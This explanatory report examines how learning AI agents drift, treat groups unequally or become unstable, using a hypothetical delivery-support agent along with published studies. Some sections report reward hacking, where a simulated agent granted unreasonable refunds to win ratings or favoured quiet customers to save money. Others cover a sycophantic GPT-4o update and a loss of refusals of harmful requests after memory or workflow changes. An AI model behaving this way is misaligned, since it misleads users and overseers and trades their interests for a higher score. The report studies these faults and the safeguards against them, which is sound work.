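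If the rates of false claims differ at all, the agent eventually checks only one district. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, it ends up checking only B. When the counts of the two colors are equal, the next ball added has an 11/21 chance, or about 52%, of being black, the color for B, and each black ball added makes another more likely.

This result describes the very long run. If both counts started at ten and grew at their expected rates, B would get 75% of the checks only after about 1.8 million discoveries in B. For a firm with similar rates across districts, the starting counts would matter far more.

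The process speeds up when the rates differ more or the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two regions of Oakland, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates and removing each ball with a 1% probability per round. The rates justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first region, but the model converged on sending all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents, with equal weight, reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

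Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records from places that get many visits. If 90% of checks go to district A and 10% to district B, the firm keeps a discovery from A with a probability of 10% and one from B with a probability of 90%. Since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, districts with equal rates then add records at the same pace. Ensign and colleagues note that this is a version of the weighting that survey researchers use. In their simulations, the corrected urn approached the true split. They also filtered the inputs to a reconstruction of PredPol, a commercial policing program, and its predictions then moved around the right value but remained noisy.

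The correction assumes that checks are equally good at finding false claims in both districts. If the agent mistakes honest photographs for fakes more often when they come from B than from the other district, the corrected records will still contain that error.

### Saving money on quiet customers

A limit on average cost can add to the problem, because it controls how much the agent spends but not on whom. Suppose customers in groups X and Y are equally happy with a re-delivery (0.90) and equally unhappy with an apology (0.40). Group Y complains less, and the firm counts silence as satisfaction, so it records 0.60 for group Y after an apology.

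A re-delivery therefore appears to add 0.50 points for a customer in group X and only 0.30 for one in group Y. Leaving vouchers aside, the budget of 5 euros per case allows the agent to re-deliver half of all orders. The highest measured score comes from re-delivering every order in group X and none in group Y:

| Policy | Average cost | Measured satisfaction | True satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
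| Half of each group gets a re-delivery | 5 euros | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| All of group X, none of group Y | 5 euros | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The unequal policy looks better to managers even though it satisfies no more customers. The multiplier from the constrained method would produce this policy automatically because, at 0.05 points per euro, spending the extra 8 euros on a re-delivery reduces the agent's reward by 0.40 points. That is less than the apparent gain in group X and more than the apparent gain in group Y.

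No term in this reward refers to a group. The agent only needs a clue about who will stay quiet, such as the wording of the first message. It can use the same kind of clue to single out customers who reward harmful replies.

### Audits of agents and judges

Deployed systems respond to clues of this kind, although most of the evidence concerns a single answer or score rather than a learning loop.

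In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) sent Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, 720 prompts in standard American English and five other dialects, with varying punctuation and typing errors. Rufus gave wrong answers significantly more often to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English.

Much of the difference came from one feature of grammar. Rufus failed on 6 of 108 product questions that included the verb, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?", but on 25 of 36 that left out "is", which is common in African American and Singaporean English. In those 25 cases, it searched for other products instead of answering. A rule-based program wrote the dialect versions, so the audit is evidence of how Rufus handles such text, but not of how often real speakers have this problem. Harvey and colleagues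 expect that training Rufus on a few common grammatical patterns could greatly improve its service.

A failure like this could distort the next round of training in a learning loop. Customers whose questions go unanswered may give low ratings, which the agent could wrongly attribute to its choice of action. If these customers leave without writing again, a firm that counts silence as a resolution would record their cases as successes.

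#### Names in contact-centre transcripts

Judge models can introduce bias even when the agent treats everyone alike. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 language models that grade human support workers. The researchers, who work for the contact-centre software company Observe.AI, took 3,000 real transcripts, changed details that shouldn't affect the grade, and counted how often a yes-or-no verdict reversed.

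| Change to the transcript or its notes | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Worker's name suggests another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name plus words or phrases that suggest that ethnicity | 9.7% |
| Description of the customer, such as "VIP" | 9.6% |
| Notes from the worker's earlier coaching | 16.4% |

Some reversals are noise, because a model may give different verdicts when it grades the same transcript twice. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed 1.3% of its verdicts on a repeat run and 5.4% when a detail changed, so noise explains only part of the 5.4%. DeepSeek-R1 reversed 9.0% on a repeat run and 10.9% when a detail changed, so noise could explain most of the 10.9%.

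A reversal rate also doesn't measure whether the judge favours one group. If a new name turned as many passes into fails as fails into passes, the judge would be unreliable but wouldn't favour either group. Asking the models to be fair helped a little, with changes in the reversal rate across eight models ranging from a fall of 4.2 percentage points to a rise of 0.3. The audit covers workers rather than customers, but a firm that uses such a judge to reward its AI agent should check whether the customer's name or status changes the grade.

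#### A misleading test for disparity

Auditors can also find unfairness where there is none. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models identical profiles under names that suggested six combinations of race and gender. In an early draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two repeat runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they took for a substantial disparity.

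When six groups all get the same treatment and the noise is normally distributed, the gap between the highest and lowest results is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two groups picked at random. If repeat runs of the delivery firm's judge typically differed by 0.02, the firm should expect a gap of about 0.045 across six groups from noise alone.

After correcting the test, Morla and colleagues found that the models consistently favoured some names only in hiring decisions, and the differences were small. White male names scored lowest, the reverse of what most audits report. Three of the four models came from one company and the tasks were hiring, lending and medical triage, so the result may not apply to customer support. Names are also associated with income and social class, which the test can't separate from race.

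#### Dialects and languages

Reward models are another source of error because they may score the same content differently in another dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) gives examples in which translation into African American Language changed which of two answers a reward model scored higher. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that every reward model tested favoured standard English on some topics and African American English on others. In one family of models, the average gap was 0.41 points in favour of standard English before instruction tuning and 0.19 points in favour of African American English afterwards.

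These gaps don't always affect what an agent learns. If a reward model subtracts 0.41 from the score of every reply to a customer who writes in a dialect, the penalty cancels when training compares two replies to that customer. The penalty matters when it varies from one reply to another, or when the firm compares scores across customers, for example to decide which cases go to a human agent. Because the direction of the gap changes with the topic, the firm can't repair the scores by adding one constant for each dialect.

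Firms that serve several countries have a similar problem with judge models. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judgments of the same answers in different languages and found them inconsistent, with poor results in languages that have little training data. Larger models and multilingual training didn't make the judgments more consistent.

Writing the judge's instructions in the customer's language isn't a reliable fix either. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested four open models in 27 languages and found that doing so raised scores with some judges and lowered them with others. Averaging across judges hid the effect. The delivery firm should therefore compare its judge's scores with customers' ratings separately for each language as well as for each action.

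### When is a group-specific reward justified?

So far, unequal treatment has been accidental. A firm might also give some groups a higher or lower reward on purpose, and software can now propose such changes.

*VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) uses a language model to add bonuses and penalties to an existing reward. The setting is a public health programme that can't call every patient. A planner writes a preference in plain language, the language model turns it into rewards for features such as age or income, and a standard solver chooses whom to call. Software then compares the last two rounds and writes advice for the next one.

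In the paper's example of this advice, coverage has risen from 22.0% to 27.5% while the programme's main score has fallen from 82.4 to 80.7. The advice is to increase the reward for patients under 25 and decrease it for those over 60, "who are frequently selected but yield no benefit". In another of the paper's examples, a planner asks for the opposite, with slightly more priority for older patients. Both examples are illustrations rather than decisions about real patients.

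"No benefit" could mean several things. Calls may make no difference to patients over 60. They may help in ways the programme doesn't measure, such as reassuring someone who lives alone. Or there may be too few records to tell.

The programme also has to compare patients who got a call with similar patients who didn't. Suppose 85% of older patients take their medicine after a call and 80% do so without one, while the figures for younger patients are 55% and 40%. A call helps younger patients three times as much, so giving them priority is reasonable if the aim is to improve adherence with a fixed number of calls. Comparing only the results after calls would wrongly favour older patients, because their adherence is higher.

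Even a real difference in benefit may not justify using age. If calls do little for older patients because most already see a nurse every week, the programme should base its calls on nurse visits instead, so that a 70-year-old without a nurse still gets one. At the delivery firm, living far from a shop would be a better reason for a re-delivery than being over 60. Using group membership is easiest to defend when the organisation can't observe the need directly, the evidence comes from a randomised comparison, and a person responsible for the decision has approved it.

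People will still disagree about what counts as a good reason. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), members of the public reviewed simulated agents whose choices differed by demographic group. In 40 instances participants flagged a pattern as stereotyping, and in 28 they accepted one as realistic.

A planner may also want to help a particular group even if the total falls. Xiong and Tambe simulated 800 mothers, half high-income and half low-income, with up to 400 calls per round. Under the original reward, 78% of calls went to high-income mothers. A stated preference for low-income mothers raised their share from 22% to 75%, and the main score fell. The new split was almost as uneven as the old one, but it favored low-income mothers.

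A published log contains a similar overshoot. The planner wanted older mothers to get at least 50% of the calls, and their share rose from 47.6% to 53.3% in the first round. The software recorded that the share had met the target but still recommended a higher reward "to reach 50% coverage". The language model kept the same rewards, and the share rose slightly to 54.0%. Someone should check such recommendations before they change who gets help.

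### What each remedy costs

Exploration, reweighting and separate limits correct different errors. Exploration and reweighting improve the firm's estimates, while limits restrict what the agent may do with those estimates.

Exploration, or trying some actions at random, can restore vouchers to a group that lost them through bad luck, but it doesn't get feedback from customers who don't answer surveys. It is also slow for small groups. Suppose a group has 200 cases a month and the firm assigns 5% of them at random to two actions, which gives five cases per action each month. Measuring an action's average to within 0.05 takes about 138 cases, or more than two years. The firm could assign half the cases at random and finish in under three months, but then many more members of the group would get the worse option.

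Reweighting uses records the firm already has, so it exposes nobody to a worse action, but it makes estimates less precise. In the survey example, 500 weighted answers contain about as much information as 320 unweighted ones, and each answer from group Y has four times the influence of one from group X. Discarding records loses more information. The method by Ensign and colleagues discards 82% of the discoveries when the split between districts with equal rates is 90:10.

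A separate limit for each group would stop the agent from saving money on quiet customers. If each group had its own average budget of 5 euros, half of each group would get a re-delivery. Measured satisfaction would fall from 0.75 to 0.70, but true satisfaction would stay at 0.65. Small groups are again a problem. With 50 cases a month and a standard deviation of 4 euros, a group's average cost has a standard error of about 0.57 euros, so its multiplier would often change by chance. Reweighting by group and separate limits also require the firm to know each customer's group, which it may have good reasons not to record.

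#### Conflicts between fairness measures

Equal spending and equal service can be incompatible. Suppose group Y lives further out, so a re-delivery costs 13 euros for group Y and 9 for group X. If the firm spends an average of 5 euros per case on each group, it can re-deliver half of group X's orders but only a third of group Y's. To give both groups the same chance of a re-delivery without raising the overall budget, it would have to re-deliver 40% of orders in each group, spending an average of 4.20 euros per case on group X and 5.80 on group Y.

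Equal treatment and equal satisfaction can conflict too. In the survey example, if everyone gets the guided chat, average satisfaction is 0.60 in group X and 0.70 in group Y. If the firm instead offers group X the form, satisfaction in that group rises to 0.80, while group Y stays at 0.70. Making satisfaction equal would then mean giving half of group X the option they like less, which would lower the group's average to 0.70 without helping anyone.

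A further conflict arises when the agent flags suspicious claims. Suppose it catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones in both districts, but false claims are more common in A:

| Per 1,000 claims | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 200 | 50 |
| False claims flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Honest claims flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Share of flagged claims that are honest | 33% | 70% |

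An honest customer has the same chance of being flagged in both districts. But if the firm refuses every flagged claim, most of the claims it refuses in B will be from honest customers. It could make the last row equal by requiring stronger evidence of fraud in B, but the two error rates would then differ between the districts. Apart from special cases such as a perfect detector, no rule can equalise both error rates and the last row when the true fraud rates differ. Morla and colleagues acknowledge that such impossibility results also apply to their benchmark.

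The firm therefore has to decide which difference matters most for each kind of decision. For refusals, the most important measure is probably the chance that an honest customer loses a refund. For re-deliveries, it may be the share of customers with the same problem who get the same help. If the firm chooses the measure after seeing the results, it will be tempted to pick one on which its agent already looks fair.

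## Why do live systems drift or become unstable?

An agent that passes every check at release can perform worse three months later, even if nobody has retrained it. Customers, prices and survey forms change, and the agent causes some of these changes. A system drifts when such changes make earlier results unreliable. It is unstable when its corrections make errors grow or swing rather than shrink.

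### Four things that can change

| What changes | Example at the delivery firm | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming cases | A heatwave doubles the share of orders that spoil | Share of each type of case, week by week |
| Meaning of a measurement | The judge model's provider updates it, and it starts grading apologies more strictly | Stored conversations, scored again every month |
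| Users | Customers start complaining about small blemishes once vouchers become common | Complaints per 1,000 orders in cities with different voucher rates |
| The agent | A retrained version stops checking the stock before it promises a delivery | Fixed test cases, run on every version |

Several causes of drift usually act at once, so a falling score alone doesn't show which is responsible. Suppose the judge's average score for live cases falls from 0.64 in March to 0.58 in June. The March version of the agent still serves a random 10% of customers, called a holdback group, and their average has fallen to 0.61, so updates to the agent account for 0.03 of the fall. When the June judge grades the stored March conversations again, their average is 0.62, so stricter grading accounts for another 0.02. That leaves 0.01 for changes in cases and users.

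With 1,000 cases a month in the holdback group and a standard deviation of 0.30, the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 0.02. The firm could detect the 0.03 in a single month but not the 0.01.

The firm should assign customers rather than individual cases to the holdback group. Otherwise the same customer would encounter both versions and carry habits learned from one to the other. Even then, customers in the group may hear from neighbours that vouchers are easy to get, so the table compares whole cities.

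Fixed test cases are stored requests with known correct answers. The firm should run them every week, because a provider can change the model behind the agent even when the firm hasn't released an update. These tests can't detect a change in customers, and they go out of date when the refund rules change.

### When the agent changes its own data

When frequent vouchers lead customers to complain more, the complaints also change the data for the next round of training. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The urn example, in which checks kept going to the same district, is a related loop.

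Companies often treat such changes as ordinary drift and retrain. Whether this helps depends on how strongly the data respond. Suppose the delivery firm forecasts complaints per 1,000 orders each month and sets its supply of vouchers to match. If x is the forecast, the complaints that follow are

x(next) = c + k·x

Here c is the number of complaints that would come anyway, and k is how many more arrive for each extra complaint in the forecast. Retraining makes this result the next forecast. With c at 20 and a first forecast of 20, the forecasts are:

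| Month | k = 0.5 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 44 |
| 3 | 35 | 73 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 107 |
| 5 | 38.8 | 149 |

In the first column, the forecasts approach 40, which is c/(1 − k). Each round multiplies the distance from that point by k, so the distance falls from 20 to 10 to 5. When k is above 1, the distance grows.

A negative k is also possible, for example if a high forecast leads warehouse staff to check more packages. With c at 60 and k at −0.5, the forecasts run 20, 50, 35, 42.5 and 38.8, and approach 40, landing alternately above and below it. With c at 80 and k at −1, they alternate between 20 and 60 forever, like the budget multiplier that switched the agent between apologies and re-deliveries.

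Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Repeated retraining settles on a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to a change in the model. The loss, which is the error that training minimises, must curve upwards around its minimum, and there must be a limit to how fast its slope can change. The response must be smaller than the curvature divided by that limit. For a forecast trained on squared error, these two quantities are equal, so the condition is that the size of k is below 1. If the response is stronger, or the loss lacks either property, retraining can fail to settle.

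The theorem fits a complaint forecast well, but it gives no guarantee for a language model, because the model's loss doesn't curve upwards everywhere. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any step-by-step learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

Other methods change the retraining itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes one that combines the results of several earlier training rounds. A simple version would average each new forecast with the old one. At k = −1.2, averaging changes the effective k to −0.1, so the forecasts converge quickly instead of swinging more widely each round. At k = 1.2, the effective k is still 1.1, so averaging only slows the growth.

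The firm can estimate k by giving randomly chosen cities different supplies of vouchers. If cities given enough vouchers for 30 complaints produce 35, and cities given enough for 40 produce 40, k is 0.5. The firm couldn't separate the effect of the vouchers from that of the weather by looking only at past months.

#### A stable point can be a bad one

At 40 complaints, the forecast is correct and further retraining wouldn't change it. But half of those complaints exist only because of the voucher supply. If the firm kept supplying enough vouchers for only 20 complaints, it would get 30, and its forecast would be wrong every month. The drop to 30 may not be an improvement, because some of the customers who stopped complaining may have had spoiled food.

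Even if accuracy is the only aim, the stable point need not be the best. In an example from *Performative Prediction*, there are two equally large groups, and raising the predicted probability of an outcome makes it more likely. Suppose a model predicts that a customer will complain with probability 0.5 + θ in one group and 0.5 − θ in the other, while the true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the predicted probabilities of 75% and 25% match the true ones.

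The average error is lowest at θ = 0.33, where the model predicts 83% and 17% while the true rates are 77% and 23%. The squared error is 0.183 instead of 0.188 because the exaggerated predictions make customers slightly easier to predict. This point is best only for the forecaster, since a firm would hardly want its customers to behave more predictably just to reduce forecast error.

These differences are small when the data respond weakly, and Perdomo and colleagues prove a bound on them that shrinks as the response weakens. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the strength of the response is between half the limit for convergence and the full limit. Retraining still converges, but to the model with the highest error.

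### Two booksellers

Two programs can form such a loop without learning anything. The biologist Michael Eisen described one in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a post reprinted by the AI Incident Database. His lab wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91.

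Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Multiplying the two gives

x(next) = 0.9983 × 1.270589 × x ≈ 1.268 × x

With k at 1.268 and c at zero, prices rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. Eisen noted a price of $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds at that rate lead to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Under the same rules, prices would have climbed from that level back to the peak in about 51 days.

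Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only competitor. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a margin.

Monitoring bordeebook's margin over its rival would not have revealed the problem, because the margin was 27% every day. A useful check would have compared the price with something outside the loop, such as the price of used copies or the seller's last sale. If bordeebook had set its price halfway between the price its old rule gave and a fixed 60 dollars, k would have been 0.634 and the price would have settled at about 82 dollars.

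### Scores that arrive late

A correction that works with fresh data can cause swings when the data are old. Suppose the delivery firm spends 1,400 euros a week on vouchers and wants to spend 1,000. Each week it adjusts the agent's spending by the full gap between the latest figure it has and the target. If it knew each week's figure immediately, one correction would bring spending to 1,000 euros.

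But customers redeem their vouchers a week later, so each correction is based on the previous week's spending. The firm cuts 400 euros, then cuts another 400 because the first cut doesn't yet appear in the figures. Weekly spending runs 1,400, 1,400, 1,000, 600, 600, 1,000 and 1,400 euros, and the cycle starts again. If the firm corrected only half the gap each time, spending would settle near 1,000 within about two months. With a delay of three weeks, the swings would grow even if the firm corrected only half the gap.

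To find this fault, the firm should record results by the week the agent acted, not the week the score arrived, and measure the delay between the action and its score. Swings that repeat at intervals a few times as long as the delay suggest that the firm is correcting the same error twice.

### Losing earlier skills

Training for one job can make an agent worse at another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the firm trains mostly on spoiled orders, the agent may get worse at handling gift cards. The average score could still rise, because gift cards are rare.

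The training method matters. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers from another source. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the old skills, even when both methods did equally well on the new task. The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the old and new policies on the new task. This measures how far the probabilities have moved:

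KL = sum of old probability × ln(old probability / new probability)

After the delivery agent's first update, which cut apologies from 50% to 46.5% of cases, the divergence was only 0.0025. If the agent moved to 10% apologies, 20% vouchers and 70% re-deliveries, the divergence would be 0.68. The firm can calculate it without testing gift cards, so it provides an early warning with little effort.

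*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the advantage to on-policy data. A model that trains on its own outputs mostly adjusts its existing behavior. In the paper's tests, using on-policy data mattered more than the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Approximately on-policy data may also help, with less compute.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than earlier work reported, and attributes much of the damage to developers choosing whichever version scores highest on the new task. Pursuing the last gains on that task caused severe forgetting with both supervised fine-tuning and an on-policy alternative. Suppose one version scores 0.72 on spoiled orders and 0.80 on gift cards, and a later one scores 0.73 and 0.60. A firm that looked only at spoiled orders would release the later one.

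Further training can also weaken a model's existing ability to refuse harmful requests. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested became less safe after training on tasks it had generated itself, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. For one model, extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Training a model on its own data therefore doesn't protect every skill, so the firm needs fixed test cases for each one, including refusals.

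### Collapse late in training

Forgetting is often gradual, but training can also go well for a long time and then fail within a few updates. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports such a failure in a 30-billion-parameter coding agent. Over 29 logged steps, its average reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 in training and from 0.230 to 0.014 on held-out tasks. Because reward also fell on held-out tasks, a fault in the training score alone cannot explain the failure. In one late attempt, the agent wrote the commands it needed as ordinary text and never called the tool to run them.

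Learning had stopped by step 17. One standard warning sign, disagreement between the software that runs the agent and the software that trains it, did not cross its threshold until step 21. That was too late to prevent the failure, but eight steps before the developers stopped the run. The number of turns per task is a more direct sign, because an agent that stops using tools finishes in a single turn.

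#### Microsoft's diagnostics

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that instability can start in the steps just after a tool returns a result, even while average loss, reward and entropy (the variety of the model's outputs) look stable. A tool can return text of a kind the reference version of the model rarely handled. The reference version may then give a very low probability to the action the current policy takes, which makes the action's importance weight (measured here against the reference version) very large.

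Suppose 1% of the agent's tokens follow a tool result, and one in ten of those has a weight of 20, while every other token has a weight of 1. The average weight is only 1.02, but the noise in an update depends on the squares of the weights, and the one token in 1,000 with a weight of 20 contributes 29% of their sum. The effective sample size falls from 1,000 tokens to 742.

Microsoft therefore tracks extreme weights separately for ordinary text and for steps after a tool result. In the example, the 95th percentile is 1 across all tokens but 20 for tokens after a tool result. In Microsoft's experiments, the upper tail grew steadily after tool results but stayed stable or shrank in ordinary text. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

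Microsoft says it first observed the problem in large production runs, but it presents results only from small, short experiments designed to illustrate the problem. These experiments don't establish how often a growing tail ends in collapse or how much warning it gives. The advice to monitor tool steps separately still seems sound and is easy to follow.

#### Broken formats and empty templates

An agent whose performance collapses during training may still have its skills. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, to use several tools in a row. The smaller model's performance suddenly dropped to almost zero because training had made the special markers that open a tool call or end a turn so likely that the model produced little else.

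Fragments of these markers appeared in ordinary replies before the collapse, so the share of malformed replies is a useful early warning sign. When the researchers changed the prompt format, the model worked fairly well again, which suggests that the bad format had masked the skill rather than erased it. Supervised training on correct tool use beforehand kept the smaller model stable. The larger model scored much higher with this training but still collapsed occasionally.

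Another kind of collapse leaves the format intact. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found agents whose reasoning no longer depended on the task. A support agent might begin every case with some version of "I have reviewed the order and considered the options", whether the problem is mouldy strawberries or a missing parcel. Entropy doesn't reveal this, because the agent still varies its wording. The total variety of the reasoning Z over cases X has two parts:

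H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The conditional entropy H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning Z varies within a single case X. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the case. Conditional entropy can stay high while mutual information falls to zero.

Researchers have tested whether an agent's reasoning depends on its prompt by calculating which of, say, 64 prompts most likely produced a given piece of reasoning. If the reasoning is an empty template, this method identifies the right prompt only 1 time in 64. One such measure had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while entropy's correlation was slightly negative. Since 0.39 is a moderate correlation, this test can supplement fixed test cases but not replace them.

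The proposed cause is that rewards vary too little. If every attempt at a case earns the same score, the reward can't be used to favor better attempts, and the parts of training that ignore the case dominate. Training only on the prompts with the most varied rewards improved results. A firm can monitor the share of cases in which all attempts score the same. In the failed *LEGO-RL* run, this share reached 100% in two of the last three steps.

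### Drift through memory and prompts

Besides writing memories by hand for 40 test cases, Shao and colleagues let an agent with fixed weights build its own memory over 100 simulated rounds of customer service, and gave it 10 test requests after every tenth round. It behaved safely until round 60, when the share of unsafe responses jumped. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking. A single highly rated case seems to have been enough to cause the change, though this was one simulation and ten requests are a coarse test.

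Useful experience can have the same effect. A coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it stored strategies from ordinary programming tasks, and 54.4% afterwards. Telling it to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the rate only to 66.9%.

Software that reorganises an agent's steps can cause similar damage. In another of the paper's tests, a program searched for the workflow that solved the most coding problems. The best workflow it found wrote three solutions and combined them. A manager who read this workflow would probably have approved it, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed solution, even when the detail made it more dangerous.

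#### Notes that shrink or distract

An agent can also lose what it has learned when it rewrites its notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote all its notes after each task. At step 60 the notes had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% the same model achieved without notes. The paper's method avoids this by adding and editing separate entries. Tracking the length of the notes would have revealed the loss immediately.

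Long notes can be harmful too. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) tested the same note-keeping method on several kinds of task. It raised success from 64.6% to 70.7% in simulated household tasks but cut the score from 0.43 to 0.14 in a simulated web shop. Their own method keeps new notes only if they improve results on held-out tasks. Without this check, the agent solved every task it had learned from but scored 33 percentage points lower on new ones.

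The paper reports that the checked method was never significantly worse than an agent without notes, but one of its four tests has only 30 tasks and could easily miss a loss of ten percentage points. Success also fell by 6.5 points on one type of household task, a drop hidden by the overall gain. The firm should therefore report results on its fixed test cases by type as well as in total.

#### Testing with and without the memory

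An agent can let an accurate memory influence a decision it shouldn't affect. If a customer who once asked for the cheapest delivery later reports that her baby's formula hasn't arrived, the agent might choose the slowest courier because of that earlier request. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong et al., 2026) tested eight models in 105 such scenarios. Stored preferences worsened tool-call settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The researchers repeatedly refined the scenarios to provoke the fault, so live rates are probably lower. Filtering memories for relevance didn't fully solve the problem.

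The clearest way to find such effects is to run the same case twice, once with the memory and once with a neutral replacement. *DriftGuard* (2026) does this and compares both the next action and the final result. The agent can choose a different tool, use different settings for it or change the order of steps. Comparing the final results shows whether that change was harmless, broke a rule or left the task unfinished. The delivery firm could run its fixed test cases this way every night.

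Repeated summarising changes an agent's memory more slowly. If each summary keeps each detail with 95% probability, about 36% of details survive 20 summaries. "Prefers a voucher for small problems" can become "prefers vouchers", and the agent then offers one for a large problem, such as a ruined birthday cake. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes to measure this drift by comparing the current memory with a ledger of verified facts. Software converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates the distance between them. That distance may be small even when the difference is important, as between "refund after approval" and "refund without approval". For rules about money, the firm would do better to compare the entries word for word.

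## Which safeguards keep a learning loop from doing harm?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update despite having several layers of checks.

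OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. Developers test many small changes separately, then combine them into one version. In this version, the changes concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. OpenAI hasn't published how much weight each signal gets.

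To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest refusal scores 0.30 points higher than a flattering reply under the main reward. One change adds 0.20 to the flattering reply's score and another adds 0.15. The honest refusal still scores higher if only one change is made, but if both are, the flattering reply scores 0.05 higher. Ten optional changes can produce 1,024 versions, far too many to test, but a company can at least test the version it plans to release. OpenAI did this and still released a model with the fault.

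### What the checks missed

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a new version on stored prompts, generally showed good results. But no release test measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so they didn't cover flattery of ordinary users.

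The A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Since the update had added thumbs ratings to the reward, the test partly measured whether training had raised the score it was meant to raise. A larger test would have made the results more precise without fixing this problem.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, which it now calls the wrong decision. This is easier to judge in hindsight, because testers may have vague doubts about many versions that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI doesn't say how often this happens. A company could find out by recording testers' opinions before anyone sees the A/B results and comparing them with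 what happens later.

| Check | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Known faults for which someone has written a test | New kinds of fault |
| Expert testers | Odd behaviour that nobody has defined yet | Rare faults and slow effects |
| A/B test | Harm that users notice and the chosen measures record | Faults that users like |
| Monitoring after release | Faults too rare or too new for the earlier checks | Harm that leaves no trace in the logs |

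After the rollback, OpenAI said that problems with hallucination (invented facts), deception, reliability or personality could block a release, even if A/B test results were good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgment. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early. These were plans from May 2025, so they don't show that the new process works.

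### Testing the reward before training

Those checks all examine a trained model, but a company can find some faults earlier and more cheaply by scoring a few deliberately useless policies before training.

Suppose the delivery firm fills in missing ratings with its average of 0.59. An agent that never replies costs 0.10 euros per case, emits the standard 0.1 kg of carbon and gets no ratings. With weights of 0.05 on cost and carbon, it scores 0.58, while a voucher scores 0.395. The firm would learn from this simple calculation that its reward favours not replying.

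The same test shows that accuracy is a bad reward for detecting fraud. In the earlier example of district B, the detector classifies 89.5% of claims correctly, but an agent that never flags anything classifies 95% correctly. A better score is Youden's J, which adds the share of false claims caught to the share of honest claims passed, then subtracts 1. The detector scores 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7, and the agent that never flags anything scores zero.

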